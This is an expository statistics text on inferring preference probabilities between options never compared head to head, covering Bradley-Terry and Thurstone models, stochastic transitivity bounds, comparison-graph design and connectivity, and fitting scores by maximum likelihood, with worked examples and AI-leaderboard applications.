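# Estimating preference probabilities between options that were never compared directly

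## The problem and the simplest indirect estimate

Paired comparison measures preference or ability by comparing options two at a time and recording which one wins. The options can be chess players, wines, essays or a chatbot's answers, and a game, a judge or a public vote can decide the winner. The statistical theory goes back to the late 1920s. Most applications compare only some of the pairs, but people want to know about the others too.

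The gaps come mainly from the number of pairs. With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 options make 45 and 100 make 4,950. Arena (2026), a website whose visitors read two AI models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one, had 427 models on its text leaderboard on 22 November 2026, which makes 90,951 pairs. The 9,241,799 votes behind the leaderboard average about 102 per pair, but they cannot be spread evenly. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), new and leading models can appear more often than others, and old ones are retired from the voting, so a model added after another has been retired is never compared with it. The policy also requires at least one publicly available model in every battle, so two unreleased models are never compared. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) uses an older log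 of Arena votes on 129 models, in which only 2,650 of the 8,256 possible pairs had 50 or more votes that were not ties.

Sometimes a whole class of pairs is missing. *CHSM8* (2026), a study of a chess-playing neural network, includes a group of publicly available chess models that never played one another. They are connected because they all played the study's own models and Stockfish, a standard chess engine.

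Leaderboard operators need the missing probabilities because a ranking orders every pair of entries, including pairs that were never compared. Developers who train chatbots on human preferences need them too. They use pairs of answers that people have judged to fit a reward model, a program that scores how much people would like any answer, and then apply it to answers nobody has judged. Reviewers of medical evidence have the same problem when trials have tested each of two drugs against a placebo but never against each other.

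### Probabilities, odds and scores

We want to estimate a preference probability, written p(A over B), which is the chance that option A beats option B in a single comparison. Comparisons between A and B are head-to-head data for that pair. An indirect estimate uses only comparisons that involve other options.

The comparison graph has a point for each option and a link between any two that have been compared at least once. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) also weights each link by the number of times the two options were compared. An indirect estimate for A and C needs a path of links from A to C.

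A probability p can also be written as odds, p/(1 − p), so a 75% chance is odds of 3, or 3 to 1. The natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, is more convenient because it is 0 when p is 50%, and swapping the two options only changes its sign.

Most methods then give every option a single number, its score, and let the difference between two scores fix the preference probability. The curve that turns a score difference into a probability is the link function, g:

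p(A over B) = g(s_A − s_B)

(Statisticians often use the name for the inverse of this curve, which turns a probability into a score difference.) When the options are an AI model's answers, the score is usually called the reward. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves them unchanged, as Lambert (2026) points out for reward models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

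A full table of preference probabilities for n options has n(n − 1)/2 entries, which could in principle take any values. Scores replace them with n − 1 free numbers. For Arena's leaderboard, 426 numbers replace 90,951. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a trade of expressive power for parsimony. The reduction makes an indirect estimate possible, but it can also make the estimate wrong.

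### The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models

Two link functions dominate. In the Bradley-Terry model the log-odds of a preference equal the difference of the two scores:

p(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

An equivalent form gives each option a positive strength π = e^s and sets p(A over B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B). If A has three times the strength of B, it wins three times for each loss to B.

The model was developed for chess. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo, in *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (2001, translated from a German paper of 1928), explains that tournaments of the time usually had every player meet every other the same number of times and ranked them by games won. He wanted a method for tournaments in which some pairs met more often than others. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, knows of no earlier publication of the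 formula for chess strength. Hardly anyone followed up Zermelo's work. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same model independently in 1952, and the chess ratings that Arpad Elo introduced in the 1960s also rest on it. Arena now uses the model to compute its scores, and its *FAQ* cites the model's record with pairwise comparisons, its speed and the ease of adding further factors.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, had published the other standard model in 1927. Thurstone started from the fact that people are inconsistent. Show someone the same two handwriting specimens on several days and the verdict may change, because the impression each specimen makes fluctuates. Suppose that the impressions of each specimen follow a normal distribution around a typical value, its score, and that the judge picks whichever specimen makes the better impression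 at that moment. The difference between two such impressions also follows a normal distribution, so the preference probability is an area under the normal curve:

p(A over B) = Φ(s_A − s_B)

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. This is the simplest of Thurstone's five cases, Case V, in which all options fluctuate equally and independently. Thurstone wrote it with an extra factor of 1.4142, the square root of 2, which only sets the unit in which the scores come out. The general law lets each option have its own amount of fluctuation and lets the two impressions in a comparison move together.

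Thurstone regarded the normal curve as part of the scale's definition for a single judge, but as an assumption for a group of judges. He thought the assumption was safe unless prejudices for or against particular features split the group. This caveat matters for leaderboards because their votes come from large groups.

The Bradley-Terry model can be derived in the same way, using the Gumbel distribution, which is skewed, in place of the normal. On ordinary data, the two fitted models are usually very similar (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*).

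### Four options and two missing pairs

A small made-up data set shows how an indirect estimate works. It has four options, A, B, C and D. Judges compare A with B, B with C, C with D, and A with D, 100 times each, with no ties. They never compare A with C or B with D.

| Pair | Wins in 100 | Odds | Log-odds | Score difference under Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 75 | 3 | 1.099 | 0.674 |
| B over C | 80 | 4 | 1.386 | 0.842 |
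| A over D | 60 | 1.5 | 0.405 | 0.253 |
| D over C | 88 | 7.33 | 1.992 | 1.175 |
| A over C | never compared | | | |
| B over D | never compared | | | |

The comparison graph is a square with both diagonals missing. How often would A beat C?

### The chain rule

If scores exist, the answer takes one line of algebra. The gap between A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C:

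s_A − s_C = (s_A − s_B) + (s_B − s_C)

Nobody observes the scores, but each gap on the right belongs to a pair that has met, and the inverse of the link function, g⁻¹, recovers the gap from the preference probability. Putting the sum back through g gives the chain rule:

p(A over C) = g( g⁻¹(p(A over B)) + g⁻¹(p(B over C)) )

Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, prove the rule in this general form. They require g to rise strictly from 0 to 1, so that every probability strictly between 0 and 1 corresponds to exactly one score gap. They also require g to be symmetric, so that p(A over B) and p(B over A) add up to 1, and assume it is smooth, which they need for later results about sensitivity. The rule does not depend on the particular shape of g, and a longer path just adds more terms to the sum.

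Under Bradley-Terry, g⁻¹ gives the log-odds. Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds, so if A beats B with probability 0.75 (odds of 3) and B beats C with probability 0.80 (odds of 4), the odds that A beats C are 3 × 4 = 12, which is a probability of 12/13, or 0.923. Multiplying the probabilities instead is an easy mistake to make. It gives 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60, which would make A a weaker favourite against C than B is, even though A usually beats B.

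The product 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60 is the probability that A beats B in one comparison and B beats C in another, independent one. This interpretation helps justify the rule that Hamilton and colleagues credit to Jech (1983). Suppose we count that outcome as a win for A over C, count the reverse outcome, in which B beats A and C beats B, as a win for C, and leave mixed cases undecided. C then wins with probability 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05, and the ratio of A's probability to C's is again 12. Jech called the result the only correct way to compare records in an incomplete tournament, which Hamilton and colleagues find "a little bold". Their doubt is reasonable, because the procedure discards the 35% of cases that are mixed, and the odds in a real comparison of A and C need not match the odds in the remaining cases.

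The same survey gives a 1955 argument by I. J. Good in the opposite direction. If odds multiply along every chain and each option's strength is a single number, the Bradley-Terry model follows. Multiplying odds to estimate a missing pair therefore assumes that model, even if the analyst never fits scores.

Thurstone's model uses the same steps and gives a slightly higher estimate. The two gaps are 0.674 and 0.842, which add up to 1.516. In a standard normal distribution, 93.5% of values lie below 1.516, so p(A over C) = 0.935. The odds are about 14.4 to 1, compared with 12 to 1 under Bradley-Terry. Both models fit the observed 75% and 80% exactly, so these two results can't be used to choose between the estimates.

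The gap between the models' estimates grows as preferences become more lopsided. Suppose A beat B and B beat C, each 95% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of A beating C would be 19 × 19 = 361 to 1, so C would win about once in 362 meetings. Under Thurstone's model, C would win about once in 2,000. This difference hardly matters for a ranking, but an estimate of the probability of a rare upset depends mostly on the choice of link function.

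A second path from A to C goes through D. Its Bradley-Terry odds are 1.5 × 7.33 = 11, a probability of 0.917; Thurstone's model gives 0.923. The missing pair, B and D, also has two paths. The path through A gives odds of 1/3 × 1.5 = 0.5 that B is preferred to D, a probability of 0.333. The path through C gives odds of 0.545, a probability of 0.353.

If one set of scores described the four options perfectly and the observed shares were exact, both paths would agree. There are four observed pairs but only three free score differences, so the extra observation lets us compare the paths and see the gap between 12 and 11. With 100 comparisons per pair, a gap this small could easily be due to chance. In practice, an analyst fits all the scores at once, which combines the two paths and gives more weight to the more informative one.

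### What the arithmetic leaves open

Whether the chain rule fits the data depends on the judges and the options, so it can't be proved by algebra. Preferences can be circular, as in rock-paper-scissors, and then no set of scores fits them. Bakshi and colleagues found a milder failure in the Arena votes, where closely related models beat each other by wider margins than their scores imply. An analyst who distrusts the link function can instead use weaker transitivity assumptions, which give a bound on p(A over C) rather than a single estimate.

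The estimate of 0.923 is also subject to sampling error, because it rests on two observed shares and repeating the 200 comparisons would give somewhat different ones. If A had beaten B 70 times and B had beaten C 75 times, the odds would have been 7 and the estimate 0.875. With 80 and 85 wins, the odds would have been about 22.7 and the estimate 0.958. Shifts of five wins in 100 are common, and here they add up along the path.

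The number of comparisons needed depends heavily on how one-sided the preferences are. The score range, the largest score minus the smallest in log-odds units, measures this and is about 2.4 in the four-option data. One hundred comparisons of a pair are enough to estimate a 75% preference fairly accurately. If the preference is 99%, the less preferred option wins only one comparison in a hundred on average, and in more than a third of such samples it never wins. The observed odds are then infinite, so the chain rule has no finite gap to add.

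## Choosing how much transitivity to assume

The chain rule gives a single number for A against C because it assumes a score for every option and a known link function. Weaker assumptions, known as stochastic transitivity, also restrict a missing probability, though usually only to a range. Economists and psychologists worked out the main versions in the 1950s and 1960s. How much an analyst can infer about a pair that was never compared depends on which version they accept.

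### Weak, moderate and strong transitivity

Take any three options X, Y and Z, where X beats Y at least half the time and Y beats Z at least half the time. The conditions differ in what they require of X against Z:

- **Weak:** p(X over Z) is at least 0.5.
- **Moderate:** p(X over Z) is at least the smaller of p(X over Y) and p(Y over Z).
- **Strong:** p(X over Z) is at least the larger of the two.

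Strong transitivity implies moderate transitivity, which in turn implies weak transitivity. Weak transitivity preserves the direction of preference but almost none of its strength. He and Natenzon (2023) point out in *Moderate Utility* that if X beats Y 95% of the time and Y beats Z 95% of the time, X could beat Z only 51% of the time without violating weak transitivity.

They also measure how much each condition rules out. With three options in a known order, there are six ways to rank the three preference probabilities by size. Weak transitivity permits all six, moderate transitivity permits four, and strong transitivity permits the two in which the top option's probability of beating the bottom one is the largest. The differences grow quickly with more options, and with five, moderate transitivity permits fewer than one in 17 of the rankings that weak transitivity permits.

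Strong transitivity can be too strong an assumption when some pairs are harder to compare than others. The standard example comes from the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen. In the statistician Leonard Savage's retelling, a child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony, and is then offered a second bicycle, identical except that it has a bell. The child would always choose the bicycle with the bell over the plain one, but still hesitates between it and the pony. Under strong transitivity, the child would have to choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony every time. Moderate transitivity, in the slightly stricter form that He and Natenzon use, requires only that the child choose it more than half the time.

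Their explanation divides the difference in value by a measure of how unlike the two options are:

p(X over Y) = F( (u_X − u_Y) / d(X, Y) )

Here u is the value of an option, d is the dissimilarity of the pair, and F is an increasing curve. Adding a bell to a bicycle noticeably changes the probability that it is preferred to a similar bicycle, because d is small, but hardly changes the probability that it is preferred to a pony, because d is large. He and Natenzon prove that preference probabilities satisfy moderate transitivity exactly when they fit a formula of this kind in which d behaves like a distance, meaning that the direct distance from X to Z is never longer than the distance through Y. Without that requirement on d, the formula can fit any preference probabilities that satisfy weak transitivity.

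Thurstone's general law is a special case of this formula, with d equal to the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions. It therefore guarantees only moderate transitivity. Case V assumes equal and independent fluctuations, which makes d the same for every pair, so it also guarantees strong transitivity.

### Why score models are stricter still

When d is the same for every pair, the formula becomes the score model from the previous section. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) calls this class linear stochastic transitivity, and it includes Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's Case V. Every score model satisfies strong transitivity, because if X scores at least as high as Y and Y at least as high as Z, the gap from X to Z is at least as large as the gap from X to Y or the gap from Y to Z.

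The reverse does not hold. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, give an example with four cars that travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres on a litre of fuel. The cars rank in the same order for comfort. Buyers always choose the more economical car if the difference is at least 10 kilometres per litre, and otherwise they choose mostly by comfort. The resulting preferences include these four:

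| Pair | Preference probability |
|---|---|
| Car 1 over car 2 | 6/8 |
| Car 3 over car 4 | 5/8 |
| Car 1 over car 3 | 7/8 |
| Car 2 over car 4 | 1 |

Strong transitivity holds for these cars, but no set of scores fits them. Car 1 beats car 2 more often than car 3 beats car 4, so the gap between 1 and 2 would have to be larger than the gap between 3 and 4. Adding the gap between 2 and 3 to both sides makes the gap between 1 and 3 larger than the gap between 2 and 4. Car 1 should then beat car 3 at least as often as car 2 beats car 4, but it does so less often. Changing the link function doesn't help, because the argument requires only that a bigger gap never lowers the probability.

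The example extends to any number of options if each car is replaced by a group containing a quarter of them. Shah and colleagues show that even the best-fitting score model then estimates the probabilities with an average squared error of at least some fixed positive amount, however many options there are. In their simulations on such data, the error of a fitted Thurstone model stopped falling as the number of options grew, while the error of a method that used no link function kept falling.

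The Bradley-Terry model is narrower than score models in general because it also fixes the shape of the curve. It is distinguished by a product rule, which He and Natenzon credit to the psychologist Duncan Luce. Under this rule, if each pair is compared once, independently, the cycle in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X is as likely as the reverse cycle. The chain-rule estimate for A against C satisfies the rule: 0.75 × 0.80 × 1/13 and 12/13 × 0.20 × 0.25 both equal 0.046.

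### Bounds for A against C

In the four-option data, there are two routes from A to C. On the first, A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time. On the second, A beats D 60% of the time and D beats C 88% of the time. Every step on both routes goes from a stronger option to a weaker one, so each condition applies directly.

Weak transitivity implies that p(A over C) is at least 0.5. Moderate transitivity implies that it is at least 0.75 through B and at least 0.60 through D. Both bounds must hold, so p(A over C) is at least 0.75. Strong transitivity raises the bounds to 0.80 through B and 0.88 through D, so p(A over C) is at least 0.88. The Bradley-Terry estimates were 0.923 through B and 0.917 through D.

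None of the three conditions sets an upper limit on how often A beats C, so A might win every time. Upper limits arise when a pair lies within a wider pair in the ranking whose probability is known, and A and C are already the two ends of this ranking. The strong condition's lower bound of 0.88 comes from D's record against C and would be the same if A beat D only 51% of the time. A score model uses both results, adding the score gap between A and D to the gap between D and C.

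### B against D, which share only opponents

B and D are harder to compare. Every path between them goes through A, which is preferred to both, or through C, which both are preferred to, so no chain of majority preferences links them. Strong transitivity still gives a range for the probability that B is preferred to D, which can be derived by contradiction.

Strong transitivity implies that D beats B more than half the time. A beats B 75% of the time, so if B beat D at least half the time, A would have to beat D at least 75% of the time, but the observed figure is 60%. The comparisons with C lead to the same conclusion. D beats C 88% of the time, so if B beat D at least half the time, B would have to beat C at least 88% of the time, but the observed figure is 80%.

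Now that D ranks above B, p(D over B) is at least 0.5. Under strong transitivity, the chain from A to D to B limits it to at most p(A over B), which is 0.75. The chain from D to B to C sets a looser limit of p(D over C), which is 0.88. So p(D over B) lies between 0.5 and 0.75.

A quicker way to find the direction is to compare how B and D do against A and C. Under strong transitivity, the higher-ranked of two options does at least as well against every third option. D wins 40% of its comparisons with A, while B wins 25%, and D also does better against C, so D must rank above B. If D had done better against A but B had done better against C, no value of p(B over D) would have satisfied strong transitivity. An analyst can therefore find a violation without comparing B with D.

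Moderate transitivity allows a much wider range. If B beats D with probability y, above one half, then A must beat D with a probability of at least the smaller of 0.75 and y. Since A beats D 60% of the time, y can be at most 0.60. There is no such limit on how often D beats B, so p(D over B) could be anything from 0.40 to 1. Weak transitivity allows any value, because A comes first and C last whether B or D is better.

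The Bradley-Terry estimates from the two paths both fall inside the range that strong transitivity allows.

| Assumption | p(A over C) | p(D over B) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak transitivity | at least 0.5 | any value |
| Moderate transitivity | at least 0.75 | at least 0.40 |
| Strong transitivity | at least 0.88 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| Scores, link function unknown | above 0.88 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| Thurstone, Case V | 0.923 to 0.935 | 0.631 to 0.663 |
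| Bradley-Terry | 0.917 to 0.923 | 0.647 to 0.667 |

The fourth row assumes that scores exist but allows any symmetric, strictly increasing link function. For these two pairs, this assumption adds almost nothing to strong transitivity, because each value inside the range can be produced by some such function. The estimates in the last two rows are narrow almost entirely because those rows specify the link function.

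The bounds treat the observed shares as exact. With 100 comparisons per pair, the 15-percentage-point difference between B's and D's records against A has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so the evidence that D ranks above B is fairly good but not conclusive. Taking the highest of several lower bounds is also risky, because the highest is often the one that chance has raised the most.

### What many options reveal without a link function

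A range from 0.5 to 0.75 may be wide for 400 comparisons, but with many options the constraints overlap. Shah and colleagues studied how accurately one can estimate the full table of preference probabilities when assuming only strong transitivity.

Their basic setting has n options, and every pair is compared exactly once. A single result gives very little information about its own pair, so a good estimate has to use the results of other pairs too. They measure error as the squared difference between the estimated and true probability, averaged over the whole table of probabilities. Answering 0.5 for every pair gives an error of at most 0.25. They then consider how well the best possible estimator does on the table that is hardest for it, among all tables that satisfy the condition.

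Under strong transitivity, this error is at least a constant divided by n and at most another constant times (log n)²/n. Score models with a suitable fixed link function and scores confined to a fixed range have an error of order 1/n. Dropping the link function therefore worsens the rate by at most logarithmic factors, even though a score model has n − 1 numbers to learn and a strongly transitive table can have n(n − 1)/2 different ones. This is possible because, once the options are in the right order, the probabilities rise steadily along each row and fall down each column, so neighbouring entries tend to be similar and an estimator can pool them.

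These results describe how error shrinks as n grows, and they don't predict the error in a particular study. With 100 options, (log n)²/n is 0.21 before multiplying by the unspecified constant, and 0.21 is hardly better than the guarantee for estimating every probability as 0.5.

Gaps in the data do little harm if they occur at random. If each pair is compared independently with probability q, the error grows to order 1/(qn), again up to logarithmic factors. When a tenth of the pairs are compared, the error is about ten times as large, but it still goes to zero as options are added. Nine-tenths of the pairs in the table were then never compared directly, so a small average error means the indirect estimates are accurate on average.

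Moderate and weak transitivity do not allow anything similar. Shah and colleagues prove that the error under either condition stays above a fixed constant no matter how many options there are. Their proof numbers the options from best to worst and assumes the estimator knows this order. Each odd-numbered option beats each even-numbered option below it with a probability that can be anything from 0.5 to 1, and all other pairs have probability 0.5. If a third option is ranked between the two options in one of these odd-even pairs, it has probability 0.5 against one of them, so moderate transitivity only requires the odd-numbered option to win at least half the time. About a quarter of all pairs can vary in this way, and the results for one don't help estimate another. Moderate transitivity can still give useful bounds for a particular pair, as it does for A and C, but it doesn't support an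 estimate of the whole table.

Estimates that assume strong transitivity are harder to compute than those from score models. The estimator behind the (log n)²/n result finds the ordering of the options, and the steadily rising table, that together come closest to the observed results. Ten options have 3,628,800 possible orderings, and Shah and colleagues suspected that no fast algorithm could do the search in general. The fast method they analysed, which removes the weaker patterns from the table of results as noise, has an error of order 1/√n. *Optimal rates for ranking a permuted isotonic matrix in polynomial time* (2023) improves this to n^(−5/6), which is still larger than 1/n. *Optimal level set estimation for non-parametric tournament and crowdsourcing problems* (2024) supports the conjecture that fast algorithms can't close the remaining gap. That conjecture may be too pessimistic,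 since a similar one about a related model for crowdsourced answers turned out to be false, according to *Statistical and computational challenges in ranking* (2025).

*Feeling the Bern* (Shah, Balakrishnan and Wainwright, 2016) gives a workable procedure. The procedure sorts the options by number of wins, finds the largest group with similar totals and shuffles that group at random. It then fits the closest table that respects the resulting order. The shuffle removes the group's original order, which is mostly noise that the final fit could amplify. Totals count as similar if they are within √n × log n wins of one another, where n is the number of options. With 100 options that is 46 wins out of 99, so the guarantees are mainly relevant to much larger collections. The paper also finds that estimation is easier when many options are equally good. If the largest group of equally good options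 has k members, the lowest achievable error is proportional to (n − k)/n², up to logarithmic factors.

### When the gaps are not random

In practice, the missing comparisons are rarely random. Sports leagues, for example, schedule most games within a conference. In *Worst-Case Versus Average-Case Design for Estimation from Partial Pairwise Comparisons*, Pananjady, Mao and colleagues (2020) studied estimation when the set of compared pairs is fixed and the options can occupy any positions in it.

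Under a score model, the chain rule gives every missing probability exactly if the comparison graph is connected and every link has unlimited comparisons. Assuming only strong transitivity can leave most of the table undetermined under the same conditions.

The simplest case is a star, in which one central option is compared with all the others and they are never compared with each other. Trials that test many drugs against the same placebo have this shape. Suppose the central option beats each of the others 75% of the time. A score model then gives the others equal scores and puts the preference probability between any two of them at 0.5. But the data would look the same if the better option won 75% of the time in every pair. The model's estimate would then be off by 25 percentage points for every pair that was never compared, even though strong transitivity holds. The data would not reveal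 the error or show which option in each of those pairs is better.

Different records against the centre would help to order the options but would still not determine the probabilities. If one drug beats the placebo 70% of the time and another beats it 60% of the time, strong transitivity implies that the first drug is ahead of the second, with a preference probability between 0.5 and 0.7. More placebo trials would make those limits more precise but would not bring them closer together.

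A star is an extreme example of a design that leaves a large set of options uncompared with one another. Pananjady and colleagues show in their preprint, *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017), that such sets limit how accurate any estimator can be under strong transitivity. Their proof places the members of the set next to each other in the ranking and then reverses their order. This changes the probability for every pair within the set. It changes no observed probability, because every option outside the set ranks above all the members or below all of them, and probabilities in the proof's model depend only on which option ranks higher. The comparisons therefore cannot distinguish the two orders, and if the set has α members, the worst-case error of any estimator is at least α(α − 1)/(4n²).

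For a star with 200 options, α is 199 and the bound is 0.246, almost exactly what an analyst could guarantee by estimating every probability as 0.5. If the 200 options form two groups of 100, and each option is compared with every option in the other group but none in its own, the bound is 0.062. The same problem arises when two groups have no comparisons between them, because the proof works with either group ranked above the other. A few comparisons between other members don't remove the problem.

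Both patterns occur in the data from the previous section. The publicly available chess models in *CHSM8* were never compared with each other, and Arena's retired models were never compared with their later replacements. A Bradley-Terry fit can use connections through other players and models to give a probability for every missing pair, but strong transitivity alone may barely constrain many of those probabilities.

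Keeping the same pattern of comparisons but randomly assigning options to positions in it can make the estimate reliable. Each option then meets a random selection of opponents, so its share of wins indicates fairly well how it ranks overall. A long run of options with neighbouring ranks is also unlikely to fall entirely within the same uncompared set. Pananjady and colleagues propose an estimator that groups options with similar shares of wins, averages the results between each pair of groups, and adjusts the averages to fit a single order.

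Its expected error depends on the design only through each option's number of opponents, d. Up to a constant, it is the average of 1/√d over all options. In the design with two groups of 100, every option has 100 opponents, so the average is 0.1. Two separate round-robins of 100 options each give almost the same figure, even though the comparison graph isn't connected, because random assignment makes the two halves similar in strength. A star gains nothing, since nearly every option has only one opponent and the average is close to 1. Pananjady and colleagues prove the result for two independent random assignments. They conjecture that one is enough, and their simulations support this.

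The guarantee is an average over pairs and over possible assignments, so an individual estimate can still be poor. It also requires the assignment to be chosen at random before the comparisons, so it doesn't apply when options are paired by age, popularity or strength.

### A rule for choosing

An analyst should use the weakest assumption that answers the question, and adopt a link function only when the decision needs a specific number.

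Weak transitivity is enough to infer whether people prefer A to C, because every step from A to C goes the same way. If weak transitivity fails, the inferred direction can be wrong, even when every judge is consistent. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, gives the classic case of three equal-sized groups who rank three options as X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y. Two-thirds of people prefer X to Y and two-thirds prefer Y to Z, but only a third prefer X to Z. Score models don't avoid this problem, because they all assume weak transitivity too, and *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) warns that a violation makes their results difficult to interpret.

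Moderate transitivity suits options that differ in kind, such as a bicycle and a pony, or a funny answer and a careful one. It adds a lower bound on the preference probability between the two ends of each chain, and it fails less often than strong transitivity. It provides little information about options that share only opponents. If the assumption is false, the lower bound will be too high, though the predicted direction of preference may still be right.

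Strong transitivity lets us rank options by their records against common opponents and, with enough randomly chosen comparisons, estimate the whole table. It is most plausible when all pairs are about equally easy to compare. If they aren't, it overstates preferences between unlike options, and in the child's case it would turn a close choice into a certainty. The experimental evidence is mixed. Shah and colleagues cite studies in which strong transitivity usually holds, while He and Natenzon cite a review that found frequent violations.

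A score model turns each range into a single estimate and works on any connected graph, which is why leaderboards and reward models depend on it. If the model is wrong, more data will only shrink the reported margin of error around a wrong estimate. The strong-transitivity range is therefore worth calculating alongside the score estimate. For B and D, a decision that needs D to win at least half the time is safe under either assumption. Whether a decision that needs D to win at least 60% of the time is safe depends on the link function, so it is better to compare the two directly. One hundred comparisons would estimate the probability to within about nine percentage points, without assuming transitivity.

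## Checking that the data connect the options, and fitting the scores

An analyst who accepts a score model should make two checks before fitting it, because fitting software often returns a plausible number for a missing pair even when the data contain no information about that pair.

### Is the comparison graph connected?

You can check whether the data connect all the options by starting at any option and marking every option that has been compared with it. You then mark every option that has been compared with those, and continue until there are no new options to mark. If any option is still unmarked, the graph has separate parts.

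Suppose the judges in the four-option example had compared only A with B and C with D. The results would determine the score gap within each pair, but not between the pairs. Adding 5 to the scores of both A and B would not change the probabilities for the compared pairs, but it would multiply the odds of A over C by about 148. Every value of p(A over C) strictly between 0 and 1 would fit the data equally well, so this probability is not identified, and repeating the same two comparisons more times would not help. In a connected graph, the chain rule gives every missing gap, and the analyst only has to choose the zero point, for example by making the scores add up to zero, as Fang and colleagues set out.

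Many fitting programs hide the problem by adding a small penalty on large scores. Among equally good fits, the penalty selects the one with the smallest sum of squared scores, which centres each separate part on zero. Here A and B would get 0.55 and −0.55, D and C would get 1.00 and −1.00, and the program would report p(A over C) as 0.82. That figure depends on the assumption that the two pairs are equally good on average, which no judge tested. The only real solution is to collect comparisons between options in different pairs.

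### Ford's condition

A connected graph does not guarantee finite scores. The mathematician Lester Ford showed in 1957 that the Bradley-Terry model has a finite best fit exactly when, in every split of the options into two groups, some option in each group has beaten an option in the other.

*MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) briefly explains why the condition is necessary. Suppose one group of options has won every comparison with the other group. Doubling the strength of every option in the winning group makes each result between the groups more likely, without changing the probabilities within either group. Each further doubling improves the fit, so no set of strengths fits best.

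The simplest failure occurs when an option has never lost. Suppose the four-option data also include a fifth option, E, which has been compared only with A and won all ten times. If E's score is 2 above A's, the model gives ten straight wins a probability of 0.28. A gap of 4 raises this to 0.83, and a gap of 6 to 0.98. The probability keeps rising as the gap grows, so E's fitted score goes to infinity, and the model gives E a probability of 1 of beating B, C and D, even though E was never compared with them.

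Looking for unbeaten or winless options does not catch every failure. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) gives an example with four teams, a, b, c and d. Teams a and b have beaten each other once, and so have c and d. The only other game is a win for a over c. Every team has a win and a loss, but a's win over c makes the fitted probability that b beats d equal to 1, even though neither b nor d played in that game.

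Their procedure covers all cases. Draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of every comparison, and look for a route along the arrows between the two options of interest:

| Routes between X and Y | Fitted p(X over Y) |
|---|---|
| From X to Y and from Y to X | Strictly between 0 and 1 |
| From X to Y only | 1 |
| From Y to X only | 0 |
| None in either direction | Any value; the data do not settle it |

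The last row can apply even in a connected graph. If another new option, F, has won all its comparisons with D, no arrow leads to E or F, so there is no route between them. Every value of p(E over F) then fits the data equally well.

Two searches from any one option are enough to test Ford's condition for the whole data set. One follows the arrows forwards and the other follows them backwards, and the condition holds if both reach every option. The original four-option data meet the condition because the weaker option in every compared pair won at least 12 times.

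Real data fail the connection check fairly often when there are many options and few comparisons. Hunter had to remove four of the 87 drivers in the 2002 season of NASCAR, an American motor-racing series, because they had finished last in every race they entered. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (Yan, 2014) analyses the 2008 National Football League season, in which the Detroit Lions won no games. Butler and Whelan warn that when a fitting program reaches its iteration limit, it is usually because some scores are infinite. It is better to check for this before fitting, since the program may print the large finite scores it had reached when it stopped.

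### The likelihood and its single peak

The likelihood is the probability that the model gives to the observed results for a particular set of scores. The maximum likelihood estimate is the set of scores that makes it largest. If w_ij is the number of times option i beat option j, the logarithm of the Bradley-Terry likelihood is

ℓ(s) = Σ w_ij × ln[ 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j)) ]

with the sum taken over every i and j in both orders. The formula treats the comparisons as independent.

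Each term depends on one score gap, and its graph bends downwards everywhere, climbing steeply while the gap is very negative and flattening out as the gap grows. A sum of such curves also bends downwards, so it cannot have two separate peaks, which would require a dip on the straight line between them.

A concave log-likelihood ℓ can still have a flat ridge, or keep rising without reaching a maximum. Connectivity rules out the ridge. In a connected graph, any change to the scores other than adding the same number to all of them changes the gap between at least one pair of options that were compared, and ℓ curves downwards in that direction. Ford's condition rules out the endless rise, because moving the scores of any two groups further apart eventually makes some observed result very unlikely. Together, these conditions give ℓ exactly one peak, apart from the choice of zero point.

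At the peak, each option's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Writing W_i for the wins of option i, n_ij for the number of comparisons between i and j, and π for the strengths,

W_i = Σ n_ij × π_i / (π_i + π_j)

with the sum over the opponents of i. Ordinary logistic regression software can find this peak. Each comparison becomes a row of data with 1 in the column of one option, −1 in the column of its opponent and 0 elsewhere. The analyst should leave out the constant term, which would otherwise measure an advantage for whichever option comes first.

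### Fitting by repeated updates

Zermelo's paper on chess tournaments already contained a method that needs only arithmetic. Dividing both sides of the last equation by the sum that multiplies π_i gives

π_i = W_i / Σ [ n_ij / (π_i + π_j) ]

The strengths appear on both sides of the equation, so we solve for them iteratively. We start with any positive strengths, compute the right-hand side for every option, use the results as the new strengths, and repeat. Hunter shows that no round lowers the likelihood and that, under Ford's condition, the strengths converge to the maximum likelihood estimate from any starting point.

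In the four-option data, A has 75 + 60 = 135 wins, B has 105, C has 32 and D has 128. Set all the strengths to 1. Every option has two opponents and met each of them 100 times, so every denominator in the first round is 100/2 + 100/2 = 100, and the new strengths are simply the wins divided by 100. In the second round, A's strength becomes

135 / [100/(1.35 + 1.05) + 100/(1.35 + 1.28)] = 135 / 79.69 = 1.694

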